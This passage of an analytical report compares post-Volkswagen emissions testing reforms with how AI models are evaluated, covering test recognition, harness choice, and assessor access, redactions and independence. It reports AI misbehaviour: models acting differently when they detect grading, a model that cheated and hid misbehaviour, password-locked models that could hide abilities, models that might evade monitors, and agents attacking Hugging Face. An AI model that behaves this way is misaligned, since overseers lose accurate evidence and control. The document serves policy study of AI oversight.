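| The model recognises tests but behaves the same | Signs of recognition, with $\Delta$ close to zero over many matched tasks | Strong for recognition, limited for unchanged behaviour |
| Training unintentionally produced a difference | A clear $\Delta$ that changes when researchers alter recognition, and training records that reveal no plan to cause it | Some for the difference; outsiders have not seen full training records |
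| The developer intended the difference | A clear $\Delta$, and training data, reward rules or messages that show the purpose | No known case in a released model |

Training can plausibly produce a difference that nobody planned. Developers train models on huge numbers of graded tasks, and a model that learns what graders reward may come to behave differently when it detects a grader. Fable 5 seems to be a mild example. According to Digital Applied, hidden awareness of grading added hedging and displays of openness to the way the model presented its work, but didn't change the code itself. OpenAI also saw a slight increase in metagaming during Astra's training, though the increase varied between sets of tasks.

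Whether an unplanned difference counts as a "defeat device" depends on whether the definition requires a purpose, as the English High Court's does. By that definition, there is no public evidence of a defeat device in a released AI model. Experiments with password-locked models have shown that a developer could build one, so the lack of a known case is only weak reassurance. Unlike Volkswagen, which concealed its device, OpenAI and Anthropic have published much of the evidence that their models recognise tests.

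If a model recognises that it is being tested, its behaviour may not show an assessor how it acts in real use, whether or not anyone intended this. Recognition is a smaller problem for tests of ability, because it matters only if the model then underperforms, and further training can often recover the hidden ability.

### The developer's familiar harness

The choice of harness may affect how easily a model recognises a test, even if the developer does not intend it to. If the developer trained the model on graded tasks in a particular harness, a new task in that harness may resemble another training episode. It would have the same tools and style of instructions, which the model may have learned to associate with grading.

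But a familiar harness can also make a test look more natural. Customers use Codex for ordinary work, so an OpenAI model might find a bare interface with strange tools more obviously a test. OpenAI's simulated programming tasks used Codex and real conversations, and Astra's awareness rate was far below the rates in Apollo's artificial scenarios. The tasks also differed, so this comparison can't show how much the harness contributed. An assessor could test this by running the same tasks in Codex and in an unfamiliar harness of similar quality, then comparing the model's recognition rate and behaviour.

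OpenAI asks for a Codex baseline from assessors who measure capabilities, but its playbook leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment. In capability tests, a familiar harness can improve the model's performance, which is probably worth the model recognising the test somewhat more often. Assessors looking for misbehaviour gain less from top performance and lose more if the model knows it is being watched, so a result from Codex alone would be a poor basis for calling a model well behaved.

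## On-road tests and independent checks after the diesel scandal

A test in ordinary traffic is much harder for software to recognise. The European Union was already preparing such a test when the Volkswagen scandal broke. Member states approved the basic procedure in May 2015, four months before the EPA's notice, and voted on the emission limits in October, according to *EU*, the engineering site DieselNet's guide to the rules. Since September 2017, new car models have had to pass this real driving emissions (RDE) test as well as the laboratory test.

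### Measuring exhaust on the road

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/443* (2023) sets out the procedure in the version that preceded the Euro 7 standard. A technician fits the car with a PEMS, which consists of gas analysers, a flow meter on the tailpipe, a satellite receiver for speed and altitude, and weather sensors. It has its own power supply, because drawing electricity from the engine would change what the engine emits. At least once a second, the system records how much of each pollutant the exhaust contains and how fast the exhaust is flowing. The mass of a pollutant leaving the car is then

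$$m = u\,c\,q$$

where $m$ is in grams per second, $c$ is the concentration in parts per million, $q$ is the exhaust flow in kilograms per second, and $u$ is a constant that depends on the gas and the fuel. For NOx from ordinary diesel, $u$ is 0.001593. If the exhaust contains 30 parts per million of NOx and flows at 0.03 kg/s, the car emits 0.00143 grams a second. At 60 km/h a kilometre takes 60 seconds, so this comes to 86 milligrams per kilometre (mg/km), slightly above the Euro 6 limit of 80 for diesel cars.

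Before a road test for type approval, the testers check the portable emissions measurement system (PEMS) against laboratory instruments while the car runs on rollers. The two NOx readings may differ by up to 10 mg/km or 12.5%, whichever is larger.

### What the driver varies and what the rules fix

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Urban driving, up to 60 km/h | About a third of the distance, never below 29%; average speed of 15 to 40 km/h |
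| Rural driving, 60 to 90 km/h | About a third |
| Motorway driving, above 90 km/h | About a third, with at least five minutes above 100 km/h |
| Length | 90 to 120 minutes, with at least 16 km of each type of driving |
| Temperature | 0 to 35°C, or −7 to 38°C with an allowance |
| Altitude | Up to 700 metres, or 1,300 metres with an allowance |
| Load | From the car's actual weight to 90% of the extra load it may carry |

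The temperature limits are those for the newer approval categories. Within these limits, traffic and weather vary from trip to trip, and the driver may use any of the car's normal driving modes. The tyres must be at the recommended pressure, and the air conditioning runs as it would in everyday use. Volkswagen's stored profiles would be of little use here because no two trips produce the same curve.

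The approval authority proposes the route. The manufacturer groups similar models into a family and presents one representative car, but the authority picks the others. A technical service must drive at least half of the tests. With the authority's permission, others, presumably including the manufacturer, can drive the rest while the service watches. In a family of 20 emission types, only five cars must be tested with a cold engine and two with a warm one.

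After the trip, software checks whether the driving was normal. One check is for acceleration that is too aggressive or too gentle. Another divides the trip into overlapping stretches, each long enough for the car to emit half as much CO2 as in the whole WLTP laboratory test. The software then compares the CO2 per kilometre in each stretch with the figure predicted from the laboratory result for that speed. A stretch's emissions may be up to 45% above the prediction at low speeds and up to 40% above it at higher speeds. For cars that can't charge from a socket, they may be up to 25% below it. The trip is valid only if at least half of the stretches in each speed class are within these tolerances.

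The laboratory CO2 figure can also affect the NOx result. According to DieselNet, if a car's CO2 emissions on the road exceed its laboratory figure by more than 20 to 30%, the calculation can reduce its NOx result, on the assumption that the trip was unusually demanding. A manufacturer that obtained an artificially low CO2 figure in the laboratory could therefore get a lower NOx result on the road.

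Manufacturers also know where the permitted conditions end. They could program a car to weaken its emission controls below −7°C or above 1,300 metres without failing a valid test, although the ban on defeat devices might still apply. A test outside the permitted range counts only if the car passes. *On road vehicle emissions beyond RDE conditions* (2019) reports tests from 2017 and 2018 in which Commission researchers drove cars beyond these limits and measured their emissions.

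### One car, three verdicts

The on-road limit was originally much higher than 80 mg/km. The Commission multiplied the laboratory limit by a conformity factor, officially to allow for statistical and technical uncertainty, and lowered the factor in stages. The car must meet the resulting limit both in the urban part of the trip and over the whole trip.

Suppose that a diesel car makes the following trip and that its CO2 is close enough to the laboratory figure to need no correction.

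| Part | Distance | Time | NOx emitted | NOx per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 28 km | 60 min | 3.36 g | 120 mg |
| Rural | 27 km | 22 min | 1.62 g | 60 mg |
| Motorway | 27 km | 14 min | 2.43 g | 90 mg |
| **Whole trip** | **82 km** | **96 min** | **7.41 g** | **90 mg** |

Whether it passes depends on when the manufacturer applied for approval.

| Stage | Conformity factor | Road limit (mg/km) | Urban part | Whole trip | Result |
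|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 6d-TEMP, from September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 | Within limit | Within limit | Pass |
| Euro 6d, from January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 | Above | Within limit | Fail |
| Euro 6e, adopted in 2022 | 1.10 | 88 | Above | Above | Fail |

Suppose the car makes the same trip on a winter morning and emits the same amounts, with the city at −3°C and the rest of the route above freezing. To allow for the cold, the rules divide the urban emissions by 1.6. This lowers the recorded urban figure to 75 mg/km, although people in the city still breathe the exhaust of a car emitting 120 mg/km. The recorded average for the whole trip also falls to 75 mg/km, and the car passes even under Euro 6e.

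### The dispute over the conformity factor

Instrument error alone can't explain a factor of 2.1. The Commission's margin for PEMS error was 0.5 at the time, so more than half of the extra allowance must have had another purpose, most likely to give manufacturers time to adapt. Even the part for instrument error favoured manufacturers, because it only raised the limit, although a PEMS can read too high or too low.

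Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the limits because they wanted to restrict polluting cars and believed EU law prevented them from excluding models that had passed the test. They won in December 2018. The General Court of the European Union's *Press Release No 198/18* (2018) explains that the 80 mg/km limit was an essential part of a law the Commission had no power to amend. The court reasoned that some technical adjustment might be justifiable, but that a gap this large made it impossible to tell whether a car met the Euro 6 standard. It annulled only the road limits and postponed the annulment to give legislators time to act.

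Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. Advocate General Bobek, an adviser to the higher court, recommended dismissing the appeals, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 102/21* (2021). The judges disagreed and ruled the three cities' case inadmissible. They held that the approval rules governed access to the market and did not stop cities from restricting traffic, so the road limits did not directly concern the cities, according to the court's *Press Release No 2/22* (2022). The court therefore did not decide whether the Commission had been entitled to relax the limits.

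Better instruments weakened the case for a large margin. The Commission's Joint Research Centre concluded in 2020 that the margin could fall from 0.43 to 0.32. A year later, after more than 550 tests, it recommended 0.23, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Clean Mobility*. The European Parliament wanted to abolish the factor by September 2022, but the Council, which represents national governments, objected that the instruments were still inaccurate. Euro 6e reduced the margin to 0.10 and formally restored the limit of 80 mg/km, with the allowance built into the calculation. The size of the margin mattered because a stricter test achieves little if the regulator loosens the limit at the same time.

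### Checks on cars already sold

The road test alone would have left the same national authorities and testing companies in charge. A separate reform, *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2018), dealt with those bodies. Its preamble refers to a 2013 assessment that had already concluded that Europe needed to check vehicles after approval, so the scandal added urgency to an existing idea. The regulation has applied since September 2020 and, together with more detailed rules from the Commission, created several layers of checks.

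| Who tests | What they must or may do |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Test each family of cars in use in the laboratory at least every two years |
| Authority that approved the car | Test at least 5% of each large manufacturer's families a year, and no fewer than two, in the laboratory and on the road |
| Each member state | Carry out one check for every 40,000 new vehicles registered there, and at least five a year |
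| Recognised third parties | Test as many families as they like |
| European Commission | Run its own tests and inspections |

The minimum number of checks for member states is modest. According to a European Parliament summary, a country with 2 million new registrations a year would have to carry out 50. The authorities can charge manufacturers for tests of cars in use, but manufacturers don't choose the cars.

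Technical services now face regular audits. According to another European Parliament summary, they can also be fined for falsifying results. The Council of the EU's *Approval and market surveillance for cars* explains that the Commission can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle. It can do so only if the member state has not already imposed a fine, according to EUbusiness' *car type approval*. For 482,000 cars, the number in the EPA's notice to Volkswagen, the maximum fine would be about €14.5 billion.

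The rules for testing cars in use are relevant to AI because they stop anyone from entering 27 cars and reporting only the best, as a developer could with chatbots on LMArena. Testers must announce a series of tests before it begins and report every result, including invalid ones. They test three to ten privately used cars, and the sample fails if one car emits at least 2.5 times the limit or two cars emit at least 1.3 times the limit.

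Manufacturers also have to help outside testers. Many cars have a special mode for running on rollers, and the manufacturer must explain how to switch it on, free of charge and within five working days of a request. It must also explain how to discharge a plug-in car's battery and turn off auxiliary equipment. This is the closest equivalent in car testing to elicitation guidance, except that the law specifies what the manufacturer must provide.

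Other provisions make defeat devices harder to hide. The newest types of car must signal through the standard diagnostic socket when they are running an auxiliary emission strategy, the European counterpart of an American auxiliary device. Testers can request a document that helps them distinguish an approved strategy from a possible defeat device. If reading data from the engine computer changes a car's emissions or performance, the authority must treat the car's entire family as non-compliant. This rule is based on how the car behaves when observed, so testers don't have to prove that the manufacturer intended the change.

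But the reform has an important weakness. Third parties can supply evidence against a car, but the authority that approved it still decides whether it complies and which repairs the manufacturer must make. A finding against the car may embarrass that authority too. The Commission's power to run its own tests is meant to reduce this problem.

### Repeat tests in the United States

American manufacturers test their own cars and submit the results to the EPA, which repeats roughly 15 to 20% of the tests in its own laboratory. Repeating even a small share of tests can be a strong deterrent to misreporting. If the EPA picked 15% of models at random, a manufacturer that misreported results for six models would have a 62% chance ($1 - 0.85^6$) of having at least one of them retested.

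A repeat test has to change the condition that the manufacturer manipulated. If a manufacturer has misreported a car's road load, the EPA can find out by doing its own coast-down test, but using the manufacturer's coefficients would reproduce the error. Repeating the official cycle would not have exposed Volkswagen either. The European road test varies the driving but keeps the same authority judging the result, so it would benefit from an independent judge like the one in the American system. The American system still mostly repeats a fixed cycle and would benefit from more varied driving.

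### Did the cars become cleaner?

Diesel cars almost certainly emit less NOx on the road than before the reforms, but the size of the reduction is less certain. DieselNet credits the road test with greatly increasing compliance "under most operating conditions" and with forcing manufacturers to fit particulate filters to petrol cars. The Commission also reports a major decrease in emissions, though it is judging its own reform.

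In the government tests after the scandal, diesels emitted on average more than six times the standard outside the laboratory. A car that only just passed the first version of the road test would emit 2.1 times the standard, about a third of that average. With a limit of 1.10 times the standard, it would emit less than a fifth of the average. These figures are legal ceilings for valid trips, and they are a poor guide to emissions in very cold weather or from old cars with worn parts.

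Roadside remote sensing can help fill that gap. An instrument beside the road analyses the exhaust of passing cars, whose drivers have not prepared for a test. Each reading lasts only a moment, so it is weak evidence about a single car, but thousands of readings can show whether newer models are cleaner. Gruening, Clairotte and colleagues tried two such devices for a week in July 2017 at the Commission's research site in Ispra, Italy, using cars fitted with PEMS as a reference. They were testing the method's accuracy, and the trial took place too early to measure the effect of the reforms.

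### Plug-in hybrids

The road test sets limits for NOx and particles but not for CO2, and official CO2 figures for one type of car became much less realistic after the reforms. A plug-in hybrid has an engine and a battery that its owner can charge from a socket. Its official CO2 figure depends on an assumption about how much of its driving uses the battery:

$$C_{\text{official}} = U\,C_{\text{battery}} + (1 - U)\,C_{\text{engine}}$$

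Here $C_{\text{battery}}$ and $C_{\text{engine}}$ are the car's emissions with a charged and an empty battery, and $U$ is the utility factor, the assumed share of driving on a charged battery. An invented car that emits nothing with a charged battery and 150 g/km with an empty one would have an official figure of 24 g/km if $U$ is 84%, and about 110 g/km if $U$ is 27%. Researchers at Transport & Environment found that official estimates assumed 84% electric driving, while real drivers managed 27%, according to the Irish Examiner's *Plug-in hybrids pollute almost as much as petrol cars, report finds*.

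The evidence comes from fuel meters that the EU requires in new cars. The first row below comes from *Can Plug-in Hybrids Deliver the Promised CO2 Reductions?* (2026), which analysed 457,303 vehicles. The other rows come from Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*.

| Cars | Official CO2 (g/km) | CO2 on the road (g/km) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
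| Data from 2021 to 2023 | 46 | 138 | 3.0 |
| Registered in 2023 | 28 | 138 | 4.9 |
| Registered in 2024 | 24 | 145 | 6.0 |

The rows overlap and cover different samples, but the direction is clear. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted only 14% less CO2 on the road than conventional cars, yet their official figures greatly help a manufacturer meet its average CO2 target.

Manufacturers didn't have to cheat to get this result, because the regulation itself contained the unrealistic assumption. A more careful test of the car would not have corrected it, since no test can show how often owners will charge the battery. Regulators needed data from actual use. The Commission responded by scheduling lower utility factors for 2025 and 2027. Good measurements make a false official figure harder to defend but don't force anyone to change it. In autumn 2026 the industry was lobbying to cancel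 the second correction, even though the fuel meters showed the gap was still growing.

### Euro 7 and monitoring inside the car

The next standard, Euro 7, applies to new types of cars and vans from 29 November 2026 and to all new cars and vans a year later, according to a European Parliament summary. It extends continuous measurement from fuel use to pollutants. Cars have long had diagnostic systems that detect faulty parts, but under Euro 7 they must also monitor exhaust emissions. The European Commission's detailed rules include a system that warns the driver when emissions are excessive. Drivers get access to up-to-date emissions data, and each car gets an environmental passport describing its performance.

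On-board monitoring could catch problems that a two-hour trip would miss, such as a catalyst that deteriorates after several years or controls that switch off in severe cold. But manufacturers build these monitors into their own cars, so they regain some influence over the measurement. A monitor that read too low would hide a car's excess emissions for its whole life. Independent PEMS tests are therefore still needed to check the monitors.

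### What AI testing lacks

The reforms were possible partly because NOx is a physical quantity. Two competent laboratories that analyse the same exhaust should get nearly the same result, and they can trace a disagreement to an instrument. AI assessors have no comparable physical quantity to measure, so they could reproduce both of GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores and still disagree about which one represents the model's ability.

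European regulators also had a limit written into law. The cities could go to court over the 80 mg/km limit because legislators had set it and the Commission had changed it. AI developers mostly write their own capability thresholds and can revise them, so an outsider who finds that a model has crossed one may have no legal rule to enforce.

A portable instrument is less of a problem for AI assessors, because they can copy a set of tasks and a harness at almost no cost. They can't copy the developer's knowledge of its model, however.

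The West Virginia researchers could test Volkswagens without the company's cooperation because the cars were on sale. Anyone can also test a released AI model, and open-weight models come closest to a car that the tester owns. But a hosted model stays on the developer's computers, and the versions that matter most for a capability threshold are often not on sale.

The road test deliberately excludes extreme driving, because the aim is to limit pollution from normal use. Data on normal use suits that aim, but even complete data would reveal little about an AI model's dangerous abilities, since millions of ordinary conversations may not include a single determined attacker. Such data would be more informative about unprompted misbehaviour, which concerns what the model normally does.

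The timing of checks also matters. Many of Europe's new checks take place after cars are sold, when an authority can still order the manufacturer to repair them. A developer can withdraw a hosted model as quickly as it can change one, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

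## Access, contracts and control over publication

Under Europe's rules for cars already on the road, manufacturers have to help outside testers, and the testers have to report every result. Outside teams usually have to sign a contract with an AI developer before testing its unreleased model. Its terms can affect the result even if the developer doesn't interfere with the harness, the budget or the scoring.

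The developer chooses the assessor, and honest assessors can reach very different results. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours depending on how it counted rule-breaking runs, and another team might have preferred a different rule. The developer also has a lot of influence over the dates and scope. It decides which confidential information to share, often which passages may be published, and whether to invite the assessor back. The Torchbearer Community, a group critical of current evaluation practice, notes that assessors depend on AI companies for access, timing and the terms of non-disclosure agreements.

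A right to withdraw can distort the public record without changing a word of any report. Suppose that a share $p$ of assessments turn up something seriously unfavourable, and that developers withdraw from a share $w$ of those before publication. The share of published reports with an unfavourable finding is then

$$p' = \frac{p\,(1-w)}{1-pw}$$

If 20% of assessments produce unfavourable findings and developers withdraw from half of those before publication, only 11% of published reports will be unfavourable, even if every report is accurate. If developers had to announce withdrawals, readers would know that one assessment in ten was missing. In METR's spring 2026 pilot on AI systems used inside companies, participants could withdraw without public notice. The report covers four companies, and readers can't tell whether a fifth started and dropped out.

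### The right to block a conclusion

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR explained in a footnote that the two sides informally understood this review as a check for confidential information and intellectual property, not as approval of METR's conclusions about safety. METR said it changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. It was also free to publish anything that relied only on information that was public by then.

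The contract gave OpenAI more power than the informal understanding did, because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to interpret the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability", though it also called the work an excellent step forward. METR wanted to try out methods without the friction of a formal oversight relationship, and thought it very reasonable for a developer to check for accidental disclosure of its secrets.

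There is no reason to doubt METR's account. But this case did little to test the understanding, because METR's conclusions about Sol were reassuring and OpenAI had little to gain by blocking them. An assessor who knows the developer's lawyers will read a draft may also write more cautiously from the start, and a list of requested changes would not show that caution.

METR's assessment also depended on what OpenAI chose to share. METR knew from its own tests and from incidents OpenAI had disclosed that Sol sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour. It found this fairly reassuring, because a company that catches and reports such obvious problems would probably notice worse ones. That inference is reasonable only if OpenAI shared the worst incidents it knew of. METR also acknowledged that if later models misbehaved less, an assessor would need deep access to internal systems to tell whether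 they had improved or had learned to evade the monitors.

METR had already obtained better publication terms in the spring pilot. The participating companies could not veto the joint report, although they controlled the release of their own non-public information. METR sent them a courtesy draft a week before publication and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. But the companies removed a number of details that supported METR's main claims. METR left most of these cuts unmarked because it judged that they were not highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and readers had to trust that judgment.

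### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun hosting embedded assessors on its premises. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions of some sensitive findings.

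Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Assessors are supposed to see this material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic says they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

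Two METR documents from November show why it matters whether a developer can veto publication or only redact. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from one of them, an assessment of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A summary can't replace such evidence, because a reader who saw it might have disagreed with METR.

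The second document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is more encouraging. The public version of Anthropic's August report said that AI had sped up the company's research significantly, but by a factor of less than two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR found a central estimate just below 2 in the private version. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

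METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report could not have known how close the figure was to that threshold. Anthropic's right to redact did not stop METR from disagreeing publicly about the threshold, and an assessor should be able to publish that kind of disagreement.

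A developer may also change its own report in response to a review. When Anthropic was expected to revise part of its February risk report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. Assessors should likewise publish both original and updated test results. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors would give developers time to fix any problems found before publication. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that someone could exploit. But if the developer fixes the model and the assessor then publishes only the new result, readers won't learn what the original test found.

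### OpenAI's four pilots

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table summarises what each will examine and what OpenAI has agreed to provide.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main access |
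|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems, some researchers |
| Goodfire | Training runs, through the internal workings of models | Model internals, which its embedded researchers analyse on Goodfire's own platform |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of checkpoints, records of training and tests, monitoring records |
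| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models, raw reasoning, selected internal tests, many past transcripts |

These arrangements allow much more than testing a finished model through an API. An assessor with intermediate checkpoints can look for problems that later training might hide. Apollo had argued that tests of the final checkpoint would miss such problems.

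OpenAI still determines much of the scope. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within one training run and with agreed access and resources. Choosing the largest run is sensible, though METR won't learn whether something worse happened in a smaller one. Apollo will assess four claims, including that training did not reward subversion and that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. OpenAI needs these claims to be true, and a risk that none of them covers could receive less attention.

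Goodfire's role is the least like an outside assessment. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that this looks a lot like contract work. Such work may well make models safer, but it isn't an independent check on them.

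Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the most complete terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will have six weeks from early December, including Christmas and New Year. OpenAI must approve each staff member and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The final report will state what Transluce requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected the conclusions.

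That list could be very useful. An assessor who asks for the prompts that OpenAI's engineers use and doesn't get them can tell readers, who can then treat a low score with more suspicion. In most earlier evaluations, readers learned what the assessor had received but not what it had asked for.

Transluce has editorial control of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information", a category that could cover almost anything an embedded assessor learns. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. The board committee that oversees safety at OpenAI will receive the full version.

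Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and its accompanying statement describe a pilot in which Apollo will have a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo's rule on conversations with staff is more restrictive. It can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the team gets much better results with an internal tool that Apollo has never seen. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't get the tool, Apollo can't publish it. Apollo is allowed to say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule has a sensible purpose,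 since an engineer's casual remark may be wrong, but it also restricts publication of the kind of knowledge that an assessor most needs for good elicitation.

The terms for ending a pilot early deserve more attention. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, but its published terms do not cover what would happen if OpenAI stopped the pilot early. A good contract would let the assessor announce the early end and publish what it had found. Otherwise a developer could avoid an unfavourable report by ending the work before it was written, as participants in METR's spring pilot could have done.

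### Employee-like access without Slack

Several safety researchers complained that OpenAI had promised much more. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to have real permission to talk to employees. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with people on an approved list. If anyone else at OpenAI contacts them, they have to involve the company before discussing anything substantive. No assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

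Access to engineers' messages could matter a great deal for testing conditions. In 2025 METR had to assume that OpenAI had shared every technique known to drastically improve performance. An assessor who could search the engineers' messages might find a prompt or harness that OpenAI's formal guidance had left out. Unrestricted interviews would also help because employees, as Von Arx put it, "help you find your blind spots".

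OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list and can ask OpenAI to confirm things they have heard informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That seems true, but Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access, which makes it hard to argue that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise.

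Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for choosing credible partners for the pilots when nobody was forcing it to act, but says the terms fall short of Altman's September pledge. OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible, but fears that OpenAI is retreating to a weaker commitment by citing the accord instead of Altman's pledge.

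### AEF-1 and the open letter

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of research organisations, has tried to set common terms for such contracts. Its AEF-1 standard lists minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations and includes a checklist that assessors can publish with their results. One condition is that the developer did not exercise organisational or financial control over the assessor. Assessors must also disclose conflicts of interest, including shares in the developer and staff who also work for it. METR used the checklist for its spring pilot, and Transluce will use it at OpenAI.

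On 18 September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks every leading AI company to embed several organisations with different expertise, and to let them say where they disagree with each other or with company staff. Some signatories work for METR, Transluce or SecureBio, which would benefit from the requested access. Transluce's pilot is a good case for comparison because its terms are public.

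| Term | What the letter asks for | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | No retaliation for choosing reasonable methods | Can use some of its own tools and tests on the available models |
| Editorial control | Full control by the assessor | Controls the text, but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Time-limited, and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
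| Access | Equal to that of highly privileged employees, with direct one-to-one conversations | Selected models and records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Payment | Nothing that depends on the findings | None, apart from computing and facilities |
| Contact with the board | Prompt and unfiltered | Can raise concerns directly with the safety committee |
| Retaliation | Protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that survives unflattering findings | A route for disputes; no specific protection among the published terms |

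The pilot does well on payment and on contact with the board, but badly on access. The letter would let a developer redact a detail only if publishing it would harm one of a few listed interests, whereas OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact any detail that isn't public. A developer could use the broader right to hide an embarrassing but harmless fact about how it set up a test.

Retaliation is the hardest problem to solve by contract. A court could enforce a promise not to sue, but it would be hard to prove that a developer had declined to renew an agreement because of an unflattering report. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore probably write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement to the broader assessment. Independent funding would keep Transluce's staff employed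 if the relationship broke down, but it would not restore their access.

### How independent are the assessors?

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of the assessors are too close to the industry to count as independent. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluation groups, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluation groups. Under METR's own policy, the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would trust an assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman thinks the public would trust them less, and asks how people would react if oil companies had a similar relationship with the groups that assessed them.

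People involved in the forum replied by pointing to AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) then identified several gaps in the standard. The checklist covers whether staff work for the developer at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they recently left it, consulted for it or are discussing a job there. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 also does not expressly prevent one developer from controlling a rival's assessor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI, although nothing public suggests that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

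One of Bak-Coleman's examples comes from METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic. An evaluator on the team was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the checklist still correctly recorded that nobody worked for both organisations. METR evidently disclosed the talks, since Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosure page. Another assessor, though, could complete the same checklist without disclosing such talks.

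Conflicts like this one matter for testing conditions because assessors have a lot of legitimate discretion. An assessor who hoped to work for a developer could stop improving the harness a few days early, or accept the developer's explanation for a failed run, without falsifying anything. Each decision would look reasonable, and outsiders would struggle to detect the bias. The assessor should therefore at least disclose the conflict and preferably give those decisions to someone else.

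Bak-Coleman's criticisms of the checklist are persuasive, and a few more questions would easily close most of the gaps. OpenAI's protocols for its pilots already cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. The broader charge that these evaluations are "clearly captured" goes beyond the evidence. In the same exercise that included the evaluator with the possible job, METR told the public that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold. METR might have been harsher without its ties to the industry, but a captured assessor would have been very unlikely to volunteer that conclusion.

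Bak-Coleman also raises the problem that an assessor may soften its findings to keep its access, which better disclosure can't fix. METR has admitted that its need for good relationships affected how it ran the spring pilot. An assessor would face the same pressure even if it had no shares, job offers, friends at the company or other ties to the industry.

### Publishing enough to judge the assessor

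Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make the results of this access useful. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, gives a detailed answer in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that assessors should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Outsiders would still have to trust that assessors weren't lying, but they could check difficult judgments for themselves and tell which assessors were competent. Developers would also find it harder to get away with hiring friendly assessors.

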